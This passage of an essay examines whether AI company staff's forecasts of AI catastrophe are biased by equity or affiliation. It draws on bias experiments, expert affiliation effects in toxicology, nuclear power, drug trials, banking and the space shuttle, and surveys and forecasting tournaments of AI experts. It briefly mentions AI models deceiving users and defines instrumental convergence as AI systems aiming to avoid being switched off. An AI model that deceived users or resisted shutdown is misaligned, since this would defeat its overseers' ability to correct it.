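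Each agent also gave the experimenters a valuation that the clients never saw. A panel of professors had valued the company at $14 million. Agents earned $3 for coming within $3 million of that figure, and could bet on their own accuracy to earn $6. Even so, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations. The agents knew that their roles had affected them but had little idea how much. Buyers' agents thought their valuations were $130,000 too low, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

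Some agents received a fixed $9, some earned more if the price favoured their client, and some depended on the client's goodwill for further business. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. With only 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. But Moore and colleagues repeated it with another 56 agents, all paid the fixed fee, and the gap was still $5.2 million. Getting to know the client for a few minutes beforehand made no significant difference either.

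The same researchers found a weaker effect among professionals. They asked 139 auditors from a large accounting firm to assess five sets of hypothetical accounts, with no reward for accuracy. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. Years of auditing experience made no difference.

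If taking a side is enough to shift belief, the second step of the argument is partly right, because interested people's sincere judgements do shift, but the size of a shareholding is the wrong measure of that shift. A press officer with no equity in an AI company could be as biased as a shareholder, and so could a campaigner who spends every day arguing that AI is dangerous. It also becomes harder to tell motivated reasoning from colleagues' influence, because a contractor without equity who moves towards the company's view may have been persuaded by colleagues or may have come to think of the company as their side.

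Money may still have an effect of its own. Schwardmann and colleagues' review includes an experiment by Chen and Gesche in which 99 people advised others on investments. Those who had earned a commission for recommending one of the investments were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves, and this choice affected their own earnings.

### People who persuade for a living

Many of the most prominent people in the debate over AI risk have to persuade investors, regulators or the public, and are good at it. The experiment closest to their situation is by Schwardmann and colleagues, who studied 473 debaters at four international competitions. The organisers randomly assigned them to argue for or against motions on subjects such as regulating big technology companies, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare.

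Before the debate, the debaters estimated the probability that factual statements helpful to one side were true, such as a claim about British opinion of the European Union's open borders. They also estimated the probability that teams arguing their side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. Both estimates carried a prize for accuracy. Debaters leaned towards their own side by 7 percentage points on the facts and 6 on the other debates, or about a quarter of a standard deviation in each case. They showed no clear bias when dividing money between charities.

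An hour of hearing the other side's arguments did little to close these gaps. At the online competitions, most of the bias about facts remained the next day. Experienced debaters showed less than half as much bias about facts as the others, but just as much about which side would win. The judges of the debates predicted the bias fairly well, so people who know that it exists and roughly how large it is still don't avoid it.

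Debaters become biased partly because they think up more arguments for their own side and don't correct for this. This is close to what Tappin and colleagues warn about, since a person can update sensibly on each argument and still go wrong because the arguments are one-sided. Random assignment rules out different starting beliefs as the cause, but it can't show that the debaters wanted to believe anything. Spamann therefore prefers the term "role-induced bias", and notes that his students stayed biased after the exercise ended, when they no longer had any reason to favour their side. Someone deciding how far to trust an AI company's spokesperson needs to know the cause of the bias less than its effect on what the spokesperson believes.

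### Ambiguity, accuracy and the size of the stake

Mayraz sets out two theories of how wishful thinking should respond to circumstances. The first, which the economists Brunnermeier and Parker proposed, treats it as a trade-off. Hopeful beliefs are pleasant, but acting on them costs money later. Let b be how far a belief moves in the pleasant direction, κ the size of the stake, σ the person's honest uncertainty (as a standard deviation), α the reward for accuracy and η the weight the person puts on feeling good now rather than being paid later. The pleasure is ηκb and the expected cost is (1 − η)αb²/2σ². A very small bias is always worth having, because the cost depends on the square of b. The best choice is the point at which a little more bias would add as much cost as pleasure:

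b = [η / (1 − η)] × κσ² / α

In Mayraz's own theory, people don't choose their bias. It is given by b = ψκσ², where ψ is a fixed measure of a person's optimism, κ is the stake and σ is the uncertainty. Under both formulas, doubling the stake doubles the bias and doubling the uncertainty quadruples it. But making the reward for accuracy five times larger should cut the bias to a fifth under the first theory and have no effect under Mayraz's. Mayraz found no reduction, although the failed replication makes it risky to rely heavily on this result.

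The most consistent finding across the experiments is that bias increases with uncertainty. The students in Mayraz's experiment were more biased on charts they found hard to predict, and Engelmann and colleagues found more wishful thinking when the patterns were harder to tell apart. This fits Kunda's account, in which the evidence limits what people can persuade themselves of.

Paying people for accuracy has usually done little to reduce bias. Debaters who could win €50 instead of €5 were no less biased about facts. Their bias about the other debates was 5 percentage points instead of 9, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Engelmann and colleagues raised the accuracy bonus up to 200-fold, and in three experiments this neither reduced wishful thinking nor made people more accurate. In a fourth, where participants could look at the pattern for as long as they liked, larger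 bonuses did reduce wishful thinking among those who used the time to become more accurate.

Rewards for accuracy therefore seem to work when people can respond by gathering better evidence. A reward might encourage an AI engineer to run more tests of whether a model deceives its users, but there is no such test of whether AI will cause extinction.

There is little evidence that larger stakes produce more bias. When Mayraz halved the stakes, the bias also roughly halved, but he had too few students in those sessions to rule out chance. Engelmann and colleagues found that larger losses made people more anxious but did not significantly increase their wishful thinking.

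### From a few dollars to millions

The obvious objection to this evidence is that the sums were tiny. The table shows the most a person could gain from the outcome in some of these experiments, and the most they could earn by being accurate.

| Experiment | Most to gain from the outcome | Most to gain from accuracy | Gap between the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayraz | £12 | £5 | £452 in a range of £12,000 |
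| Moore and colleagues, all agents on a fixed fee | Nothing | $6 | $5.2 million on a company worth $14 million |
| Spamann | Nothing | Nothing | 50% against 20% predicting a government win |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | Winning a debate | €50 | 7 percentage points on facts |

At the offer price, the average Anthropic employee's equity is worth $44 million, millions of times more than any participant in these experiments could gain. A life-changing stake might give people a much stronger wish to believe, or it might make them more careful.

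The formulas do not help bridge this distance. For a yes-or-no event, Mayraz's theory multiplies the odds by the same factor for each additional unit of stake. Suppose that owning $1 million in AI shares halved the odds an owner gave to catastrophe. Someone who would otherwise put the risk at 10% would put it at 5.3% with $1 million in shares and 0.01% with $10 million. Yet Dario Amodei, who owns some $20 billion or more, has said 25%. The effect must level off somewhere, if only because another million means less to someone who is already rich, but no experiment shows where.

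Effects also tend to be smaller outside the laboratory. Schwardmann and colleagues found a bias among debaters that, averaged over their three measures, was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. They suggest that laboratory researchers chose especially divisive topics, or that journals favoured striking results.

By a rough calculation, a bias as large as the debaters' would lower a p(doom) of 10% to about 9%. Their gap of 7 percentage points, centred on 55%, means that each side shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.15 from a neutral view. Lowering 10% to 2%, the gap between outsiders and the engineer in the earlier example, would require dividing the odds by more than five. Either years at a company and a fortune in shares distort judgement far more than preparing for a debate does, or most of a gap that large has another cause, such as selection.

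## Experts and their employers in other risky industries

Toxicologists, nuclear engineers and bankers can spend a whole career on one side of an argument about risk, whereas the debaters and law students in those experiments had held their positions for a few days at most. Researchers call it an affiliation effect when experts' judgements of a risk differ by type of employer. Careers aren't assigned at random, so any of the six explanations could account for such an effect. In some industries, though, a detail of the evidence rules out one or two of the explanations, and in a few, later events showed who was right.

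### Toxicologists

Regulators rely heavily on experiments in which rats and mice receive large doses of a chemical. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) asked American toxicologists about such experiments, including whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical will cause cancer in humans. In 1993, for *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues put the same question to the 490 members of Canada's toxicology society, and 150 replied. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports a 1994 survey of 857 members of Britain's toxicology society, of whom 312 replied. The table shows how many agreed in each survey.

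| Country | Industry | Universities | Government | Gap between universities and industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% | 27 points |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% | 16 points |
| Britain | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% | 10 points |

In all three countries, industry toxicologists were the least likely to agree. By a rough calculation, chance alone could explain the Canadian gap or the British one, but it is less likely to explain three gaps in the same direction.

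In Canada, industry and academic toxicologists were about equally likely to agree that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's (68.2% and 71.7%). They disagreed only when a study had found cancer. In Britain, industry toxicologists trusted animal tests more than academics did (51.7% against 36.9%), but the share who agreed fell by 22 points when the statement mentioned evidence of cancer, while the academics' share rose slightly. This looks like motivated reasoning, since the industry toxicologists trusted animal tests less when the results were bad for business.

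But agreement also fell by 15 points among British government toxicologists, who had nothing to sell. Scientists have reason to be more careful about cancer results, because very high doses can damage an animal's cells in ways that ordinary exposure would not. Of all the British toxicologists surveyed, 85.5% agreed that animal studies overestimate cancer risks partly for this reason. Motivated reasoning might therefore explain at most the extra 7 points by which agreement fell among industry toxicologists, which is a small difference in a survey of this size.

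The ratings of particular hazards suggest selection. British academics were over 15 points more likely than industry toxicologists to rate six hazards as moderate or high. Four of these were prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs, chemical pollution at work and nuclear reactors, where an employer might well have an interest. The other two were alcohol and suntanning, and there is no obvious reason why being paid by a chemical company would make someone less worried about suntanning. People who worry less about hazards in general may be more willing to work in industry. The Canadian survey supports the idea that such people exist. Toxicologists who saw a high risk in one hazard tended to see it in others, and their ratings of nuclear power and street drugs, for example, had a correlation of 0.32.

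Gender mattered about as much as employer. For 27 of the 29 hazards, women in Britain were more likely than men to rate the risk as moderate or high. They were also at least 10 points more likely to agree with the statement about cancer in the table, which is roughly the gap between universities and industry. Women made up 38.1% of the academics who replied but only 22.9% of the industry toxicologists, so gender explains some of the difference between employers. It can't explain much, because even if women were 20 points more likely than men to call something risky, this difference in the share of women would produce a gap of only 3 points between employers.

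Political and social outlook had modest effects. Canadian toxicologists who thought that more equal treatment would solve many of the country's problems tended to give higher risk ratings (a correlation of 0.20), as did those who thought that people in authority tend to abuse their power (0.25). Each attitude accounts for about 4% to 6% of the variation in the ratings (the square of the correlation). Knowing a toxicologist's employer, gender or politics helps a little in predicting their view of a risk, but these traits don't explain most of the disagreement. When the Canadian toxicologists read a summary of four animal studies of an unnamed chemical, only eight of them agreed with the official panel's verdict on all four.

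Slovic and colleagues caution that they can't separate the causes of the affiliation effect. Industry toxicologists had more experience with testing, for example, so they may have known more about what animal tests can show. Also, no one can score a statement about chemicals in general as right or wrong.

Other toxicologists' opinions are one imperfect way to judge. STATS's *Toxicologists' Opinions on Chemical Risk* (2009) surveyed 937 members of the US toxicologists' society. Among those with an opinion, 96% thought that Greenpeace overstated the risks of chemicals, and 57% thought that the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, understated them. On a scale where 3 meant accurate and 5 meant strongly overstated, the two industry groups in the survey averaged 2.3 and the environmental groups between 4.0 and 4.5. The toxicologists therefore rated the industry groups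 as more accurate than the environmental groups, though some of the toxicologists presumably worked for the industry.

These experts also depended on what companies had disclosed. Fewer than 10% of them rated PFOA, a chemical long used to make non-stick coatings, as a high risk at current levels of exposure. PFOA belongs to a family of very persistent chemicals called PFAS, and researchers have linked it to several kinds of harm. *Grouping approaches to PFAS and industry funding* (Bravo, 2025) describes how lawsuits exposed internal documents showing that the manufacturer DuPont had not disclosed important information about the dangers of its products. Another manufacturer, 3M, did not share its 1978 studies of PFAS and the immune system, and an independent researcher took up the subject only about thirty years later. An expert with no stake in a product can therefore be too reassuring about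 it because people with a stake have withheld evidence.

### Nuclear scientists

Physicists and biologists see nuclear power differently, which makes it harder to compare employers that hire different mixes of the two. In *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers and found that life scientists saw the greatest risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste. The type of employer also mattered, independently of field. Scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants.

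Private profit can't explain this whole pattern, because federal and state employees were on opposite sides even though both draw public salaries. A likelier reason is that the federal government ran the nuclear weapons programme and needed somewhere to bury the waste, while the states might have had to take it. This fits Moore and colleagues' finding that taking a side can shift people's judgement whether or not their pay depends on it. But selection could also explain the difference, since people who disliked nuclear technology may have avoided federal jobs.

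A later survey asked a more precise question, about whether small doses of radiation cause cancer. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, compared 872 scientists and engineers at US national laboratories with 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticised nuclear programmes. Each person chose among three models:

- Under the threshold model, doses below a certain level do almost no harm.
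- Under the linear model, harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose.
- Under the supralinear model, small doses do more harm than their size would suggest.

The threshold model suited the laboratories best because it would justify looser safety standards. Barke and colleagues write that the choice of standard could change the cost of cleaning up and storing nuclear waste by over a trillion dollars. Among the laboratory staff, 70.2% thought the threshold model most likely to be correct, compared with 47.7% of the Union's members.

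The survey then asked which model regulators should assume when they set safety standards. About half of each group chose a stricter model than the one they believed, and fewer than 1% chose a more lenient one. This is good evidence against misreporting, because laboratory staff shading their answers to protect their employer's budget would hardly have recommended the more expensive standard. It doesn't show why the groups sincerely disagreed. Selection must account for some of the gap, since people join a campaigning group because they already agree with it. The groups also differed by profession, as 47% of the laboratory staff were engineers and many of the Union's members were life scientists.

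In 2005 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the evidence had strengthened the case for the linear model, though some uncertainty remained. If the committee was right, most of the laboratory staff were wrong in the direction that suited their employers. But nearly half of their critics made the same mistake, and the critics who favoured the supralinear model were wrong in the opposite direction.

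### Drug trials

Medicine has much more data because companies and independent researchers have run thousands of trials of competing treatments. These trials show how money affects published results, which may differ from what the researchers privately believe.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and others, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Its risk ratios show how many times as often something happened in the sponsored studies as in the others. The 95% interval around each ratio is the range of values reasonably consistent with the data.

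| Finding | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results showed that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

If half of the independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored studies would too. The ratio for harms comes from only four papers and could easily be due to chance. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. The review found no difference on the other standard checks of a trial's quality. A careful reader could therefore find nothing wrong with a sponsored trial's methods and still overestimate the drug.

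Companies can do this without falsifying data. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the ways the reviewers identified: how researchers frame the question, design and conduct the study, analyse the data, choose which results to report, and word the conclusions.

A company can make its drug look better than a rival's just by choosing which trials to publish. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and the maker of one runs ten honest trials comparing them, and each drug wins five. If the company publishes all five of its wins and only two of its losses, its drug will win 71% of the published trials.

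*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared many pairs of psychiatric drugs and found that a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when the same drug faced the same competitor without that sponsorship. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for fourteen trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve of them. In three trials with other funding, Effexor did better in only one. The length of the trial, the dose and the kind of patients explained almost none of the overall difference. Most of it arose because companies had not published unfavourable trials.

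Oostrom also found that companies tend to sponsor trials of drugs that are in fact better, and to test them against weaker competitors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry. Some of that may be bias, but a company also has good reason not to spend $35 million, the average cost of a late-stage trial, on a drug it expects to fail.

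A funder's ability to influence the research may matter more than the source of the money. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues, 2023) pooled evidence on 2,725 trials and found no significant exaggeration of benefits in commercially funded trials overall. Where the funder was in a position to influence the trial, the benefits appeared 12% larger on average. Studies that looked only at whether the money was commercial found no exaggeration.

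Drug trials are better evidence about selective publication than about motivated reasoning. Even if every researcher held accurate beliefs and reported their own trial honestly, the published record would still make a drug look better than it is if unfavorable trials went unpublished. An AI company that publishes only its more reassuring safety tests could mislead the public in the same way, even if no one on its staff had a biased p(doom). Outsiders have partly found out who was right about the drugs by running their own trials and tracking down some of the unpublished ones.

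### Bankers who bought houses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans together and sold investors the right to the repayments, a practice called securitisation. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, many people assumed the bankers had known how risky these investments were. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by looking at what the bankers did with their own homes.

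They used public records to trace the property dealings of 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation, most of them from the attendance list of an industry conference in January 2006. For comparison, they also traced 400 analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders, and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar firms and also profited from the boom, so the comparison partly accounts for bankers buying houses simply because they had received large bonuses.

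Between 2004 and 2006, the managers on average bought second homes and moved into more expensive ones. A manager who foresaw the crash should have sold a home, or at least not bought another. By 2010 the managers' property had performed significantly worse than that of the analysts and lawyers. Managers on the selling side and those at firms whose shares collapsed did particularly badly. Between 2007 and 2009, the managers put many of the homes they had bought in the boom back up for sale, which suggests that they had also expected their high incomes to last.

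This is strong evidence that misreporting and moral hazard do not explain what most of these managers said about house prices. Someone who knew the market was about to crash might have kept selling mortgages to other people, but would not have put more of their own money into housing. Inside knowledge did not help either, since the managers had better information than the lawyers and did worse. Motivated reasoning, colleagues' influence and selection all remain possible explanations. Selection would apply if people who believed in housing had gone into the mortgage business, and if those who grew worried had left before the conference.

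It is less clear whether the managers could have known better. Cheng and colleagues accept that even someone who read the information perfectly rationally might not have seen the bubble. But a preliminary draft by Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that lawyers who specialised in property had done better with their own homes than the managers had, so people who knew the market but didn't work in securitisation may have been more cautious.

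The managers' faith in house prices also doesn't show that they believed in everything they sold, since a banker could sincerely expect prices to keep rising while knowing that a particular product was bad. The managers were not the kind of borrowers whose risky loans went into the worst securities, and lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people in the business called such products garbage. Similarly, an AI engineer might sincerely give a low p(doom) and still hide doubts about a model's latest safety test.

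### Engineers and managers on the space shuttle

People working on the space shuttle disagreed by a factor of a thousand about how likely it was to fail. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

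By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the true risk per flight had been 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least two shuttles would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

The managers had to persuade Congress to keep paying for the shuttle, though they owned no shares in it. Feynman left open whether they had exaggerated its safety to secure that funding or believed their figure because they had lost touch with their engineers. Exaggerating would be misreporting, while believing the figure could be the result of motivated reasoning or the influence of other managers. Inside knowledge can't explain the managers' confidence, because the engineers were the ones who knew how the parts behaved.

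The engineers' livelihoods also depended on the shuttle, and their estimate was, if anything, slightly too optimistic. An outsider who discounted everyone paid by the programme would have dismissed the best forecast as well as the worst.

Feynman's figures for the shuttle's main engines show something closer to an affiliation effect. An independent consultant put the chance of failure at 1 or 2 in 100, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, at 1 in 10,000. NASA's management again said 1 in 100,000. The more independent sources gave higher estimates. But no shuttle was lost because a main engine failed. A solid-fuel booster caused the loss of Challenger, and a piece of insulating foam caused the loss of Columbia in 2003. If the consultant's figure was a chance of disaster per flight, the chance of completing 135 flights without one was between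 about 7% and 26%. The manufacturer may therefore have been nearer the truth than the independent expert, although NASA improved the engines after 1986, and 135 flights are too few to distinguish 1 in 300 from 1 in 10,000.

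## Whether forecasts about AI differ by who pays the forecaster

The shuttle's 135 flights provided some check on what its engineers and managers had said. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so researchers have to ask AI experts what they expect and compare the answers by employer. Good comparisons are scarce because the surveys that separate company staff from academics mostly don't ask for a probability of catastrophe, and the surveys that do ask for one usually give headline figures for all experts together.

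### Company staff and academics

Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, finding them through the programmes of 21 AI conferences. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. This 21-point gap is about as large as the affiliation effects among toxicologists. The two groups had similar confidence in the government, so company staff weren't simply more trusting in general.

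Motivated reasoning could explain the gap, and so could inside knowledge, since company staff see how careful their colleagues are. The question also has little to do with p(doom). Someone can distrust companies because of how they handle personal data and still think extinction impossible. Dario Amodei presumably trusts Anthropic, the AI company he runs, but he is not optimistic about the risk of catastrophe.

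These experts' views differed by gender at least as much as by employer. Of the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of the women.

In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed 4,260 people who had published AI papers (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But they were more likely to name hype as their main worry about AI (7% against 4%), although hype helps AI companies sell products and raise money.

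One of the questions was whether AI companies should need explicit permission from the creators of the text and images they use to train their models, which bears directly on the companies' costs. Among academics, 47% thought they should, compared with 43% of industry researchers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If pay strongly distorted researchers' views, one would expect a larger difference on this question.

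Only about 3% of those who described their greatest worry, roughly 126 people, mentioned existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues do not break this answer down by employer. If the worry was equally common across types of employer, only about 30 of the 126 worked outside universities and research organisations, too few for a useful comparison.

"Industry" in these surveys includes anyone who works on AI at a business, such as an engineer who builds fraud detectors for a bank. Most of them have far less equity than an Anthropic employee, so the surveys could miss a large effect among the people the argument is mainly about.

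The closest thing to a comparison of views on catastrophe is Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with various statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five statements that someone might use to play down the danger. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

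| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

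Industry staff agreed more than academics with the first two statements and less with the other three. These differences are uncertain because at most 18 of the 111 respondents worked in industry. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one on the first statement at least a third of the time.

Safety researchers differed from both groups by much more, but there were only about ten of them. Most had taken part in a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. People usually go into AI safety because they are already worried, so selection probably accounts for much of the difference.

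Field attributes low concern to unfamiliarity with ideas from AI safety. He asked the experts how well they knew several of them, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% said they knew it at least fairly well. Those who knew it less well were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. He also asked about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people. Of those who knew it well, 15% thought that we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

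If this explanation is right, some experts give low estimates because they haven't met the arguments for higher ones, and their pay has nothing to do with it. But worrying about AI could instead be what leads people to read about its dangers. In a small test within his survey, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever one people read. But a few minutes of reading doesn't make someone familiar with the field, so the test doesn't rule out his explanation.

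In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published in major conferences and journals for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Field's summary, roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. That figure combines researchers with all kinds of employers, so it can't show whether pay matters.

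This result is compatible with the 3% who named existential risk in the London survey, because a researcher can believe there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The wording of a question can therefore change how worried researchers appear by far more than any difference these surveys have found between employers. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking researchers for predictions hides how uncertain and varied their views are, and they point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

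The largest set of comparisons between professions, on AI progress, comes from *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. The Institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, two groups at a time. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and the Institute concluded that the groups largely expect the same future.

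Chance alone should produce about 20 significant differences in 408 comparisons. The 32 found would be surprising if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't, because the same people answered all the questions. Half of the comparisons didn't involve the industry group, and only 20 of its 76 members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The result is good evidence against large differences between professions, but 20 people are too few to show whether those with the most at stake forecast differently.

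### Optimism outside the companies

University researchers are also much less worried about AI than the public. In the London survey, 9% of researchers thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% in a 2023 survey of the British public. About 77% of the researchers worked at universities or research organisations. Even if everyone who thought the risks were greater belonged to this group, they would make up at most about 12% of it. Most of the optimists don't work for an AI company, so pay from AI companies can't be the main reason for such a large gap.

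Academics have other stakes in AI, so their optimism could also be motivated by self-interest. They may consult for companies or own shares, and their grants and reputations depend on the subject's importance. Pew Research Center found that 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

Superforecasters provide a cleaner comparison because the Forecasting Research Institute chose them for their outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, rather than for any connection with AI. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 69.8% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. The most optimistic group was therefore the one with the weakest link to the industry.

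On a question about harm, however, the public was the least worried of the three groups. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters seem to expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad, probably because they expect it to become more capable, so they are optimists only on some questions.

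### Track records of experts and skilled forecasters

Affiliation would matter less if it were clear whose forecasts come true. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to predict events related to threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Every participant therefore had some reason to be accurate, whoever employed them.

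By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI. The first three rows cover scores on standard tests of AI models.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
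| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI, but the experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, which weakens the case that people close to a technology forecast it better. Experts expected machines to be removing 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the true figure was 10,000. Experts were also further off on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

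In both fields, the experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters, but they were closer to the truth only in AI. They may have known more about AI, or they may have shared a general enthusiasm for new technology and happened to be right about AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

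### Forecasts by the heads of AI companies

Company heads have a financial reason to predict rapid progress, and they do predict it. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* quotes Amodei's forecast of January 2025 that "by 2026 or 2027" there would be AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". The panel expected something similar much later. In spring 2026 its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and thought that if this happened it would probably be around 2050. (The panel's AGI has to outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.)

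Amodei's forecast runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge it. AI reached gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad sooner than most forecasters had expected, but mathematics is only one subject and the forecast covers "almost all things". After 2027, people may still disagree about whether "broadly better" includes physical work or running a business. In May 2025 Amodei also said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That forecast can't fail before May 2030, and even then it might not count as wrong, because he said only that this could happen.

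In December 2024, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. The nonprofit METR measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete reliably, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the limit in April 2026 was about 1.5 hours for tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time. Many programmers could reliably do longer tasks, so Musk's forecast was too early.

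Within three weeks, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. At the time, the panel's median expert predicted that the record would reach only 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasts from people with a stake in rapid progress can be too bold, but someone who ignored them and relied on the panel would have been surprised by how fast AI improved.

Amodei gave no probabilities with these forecasts, and Musk gave none for the end of 2025, so nobody can apply the Brier score to them. But in the same post, Musk put the probability that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. If that doesn't happen, his penalty will be close to 1, the worst possible. The panel's members routinely give probabilities, which will make their mistakes much easier to measure over time.

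### Forecasting capability and forecasting catastrophe

For the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks. It found correlations close to zero, so accurate forecasters were about as likely to be pessimists as inaccurate ones. The tournament therefore doesn't support trusting people more about AI's dangers because they were right about its abilities.

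This is only a weak test, since few of the 38 questions were about AI. Also, a forecaster who generally expects little to change would have done well on nuclear weapons and badly on AI's test scores, and would probably give a low p(doom). The tournament can't show which of those two results better indicates how accurate that forecaster is about catastrophe.

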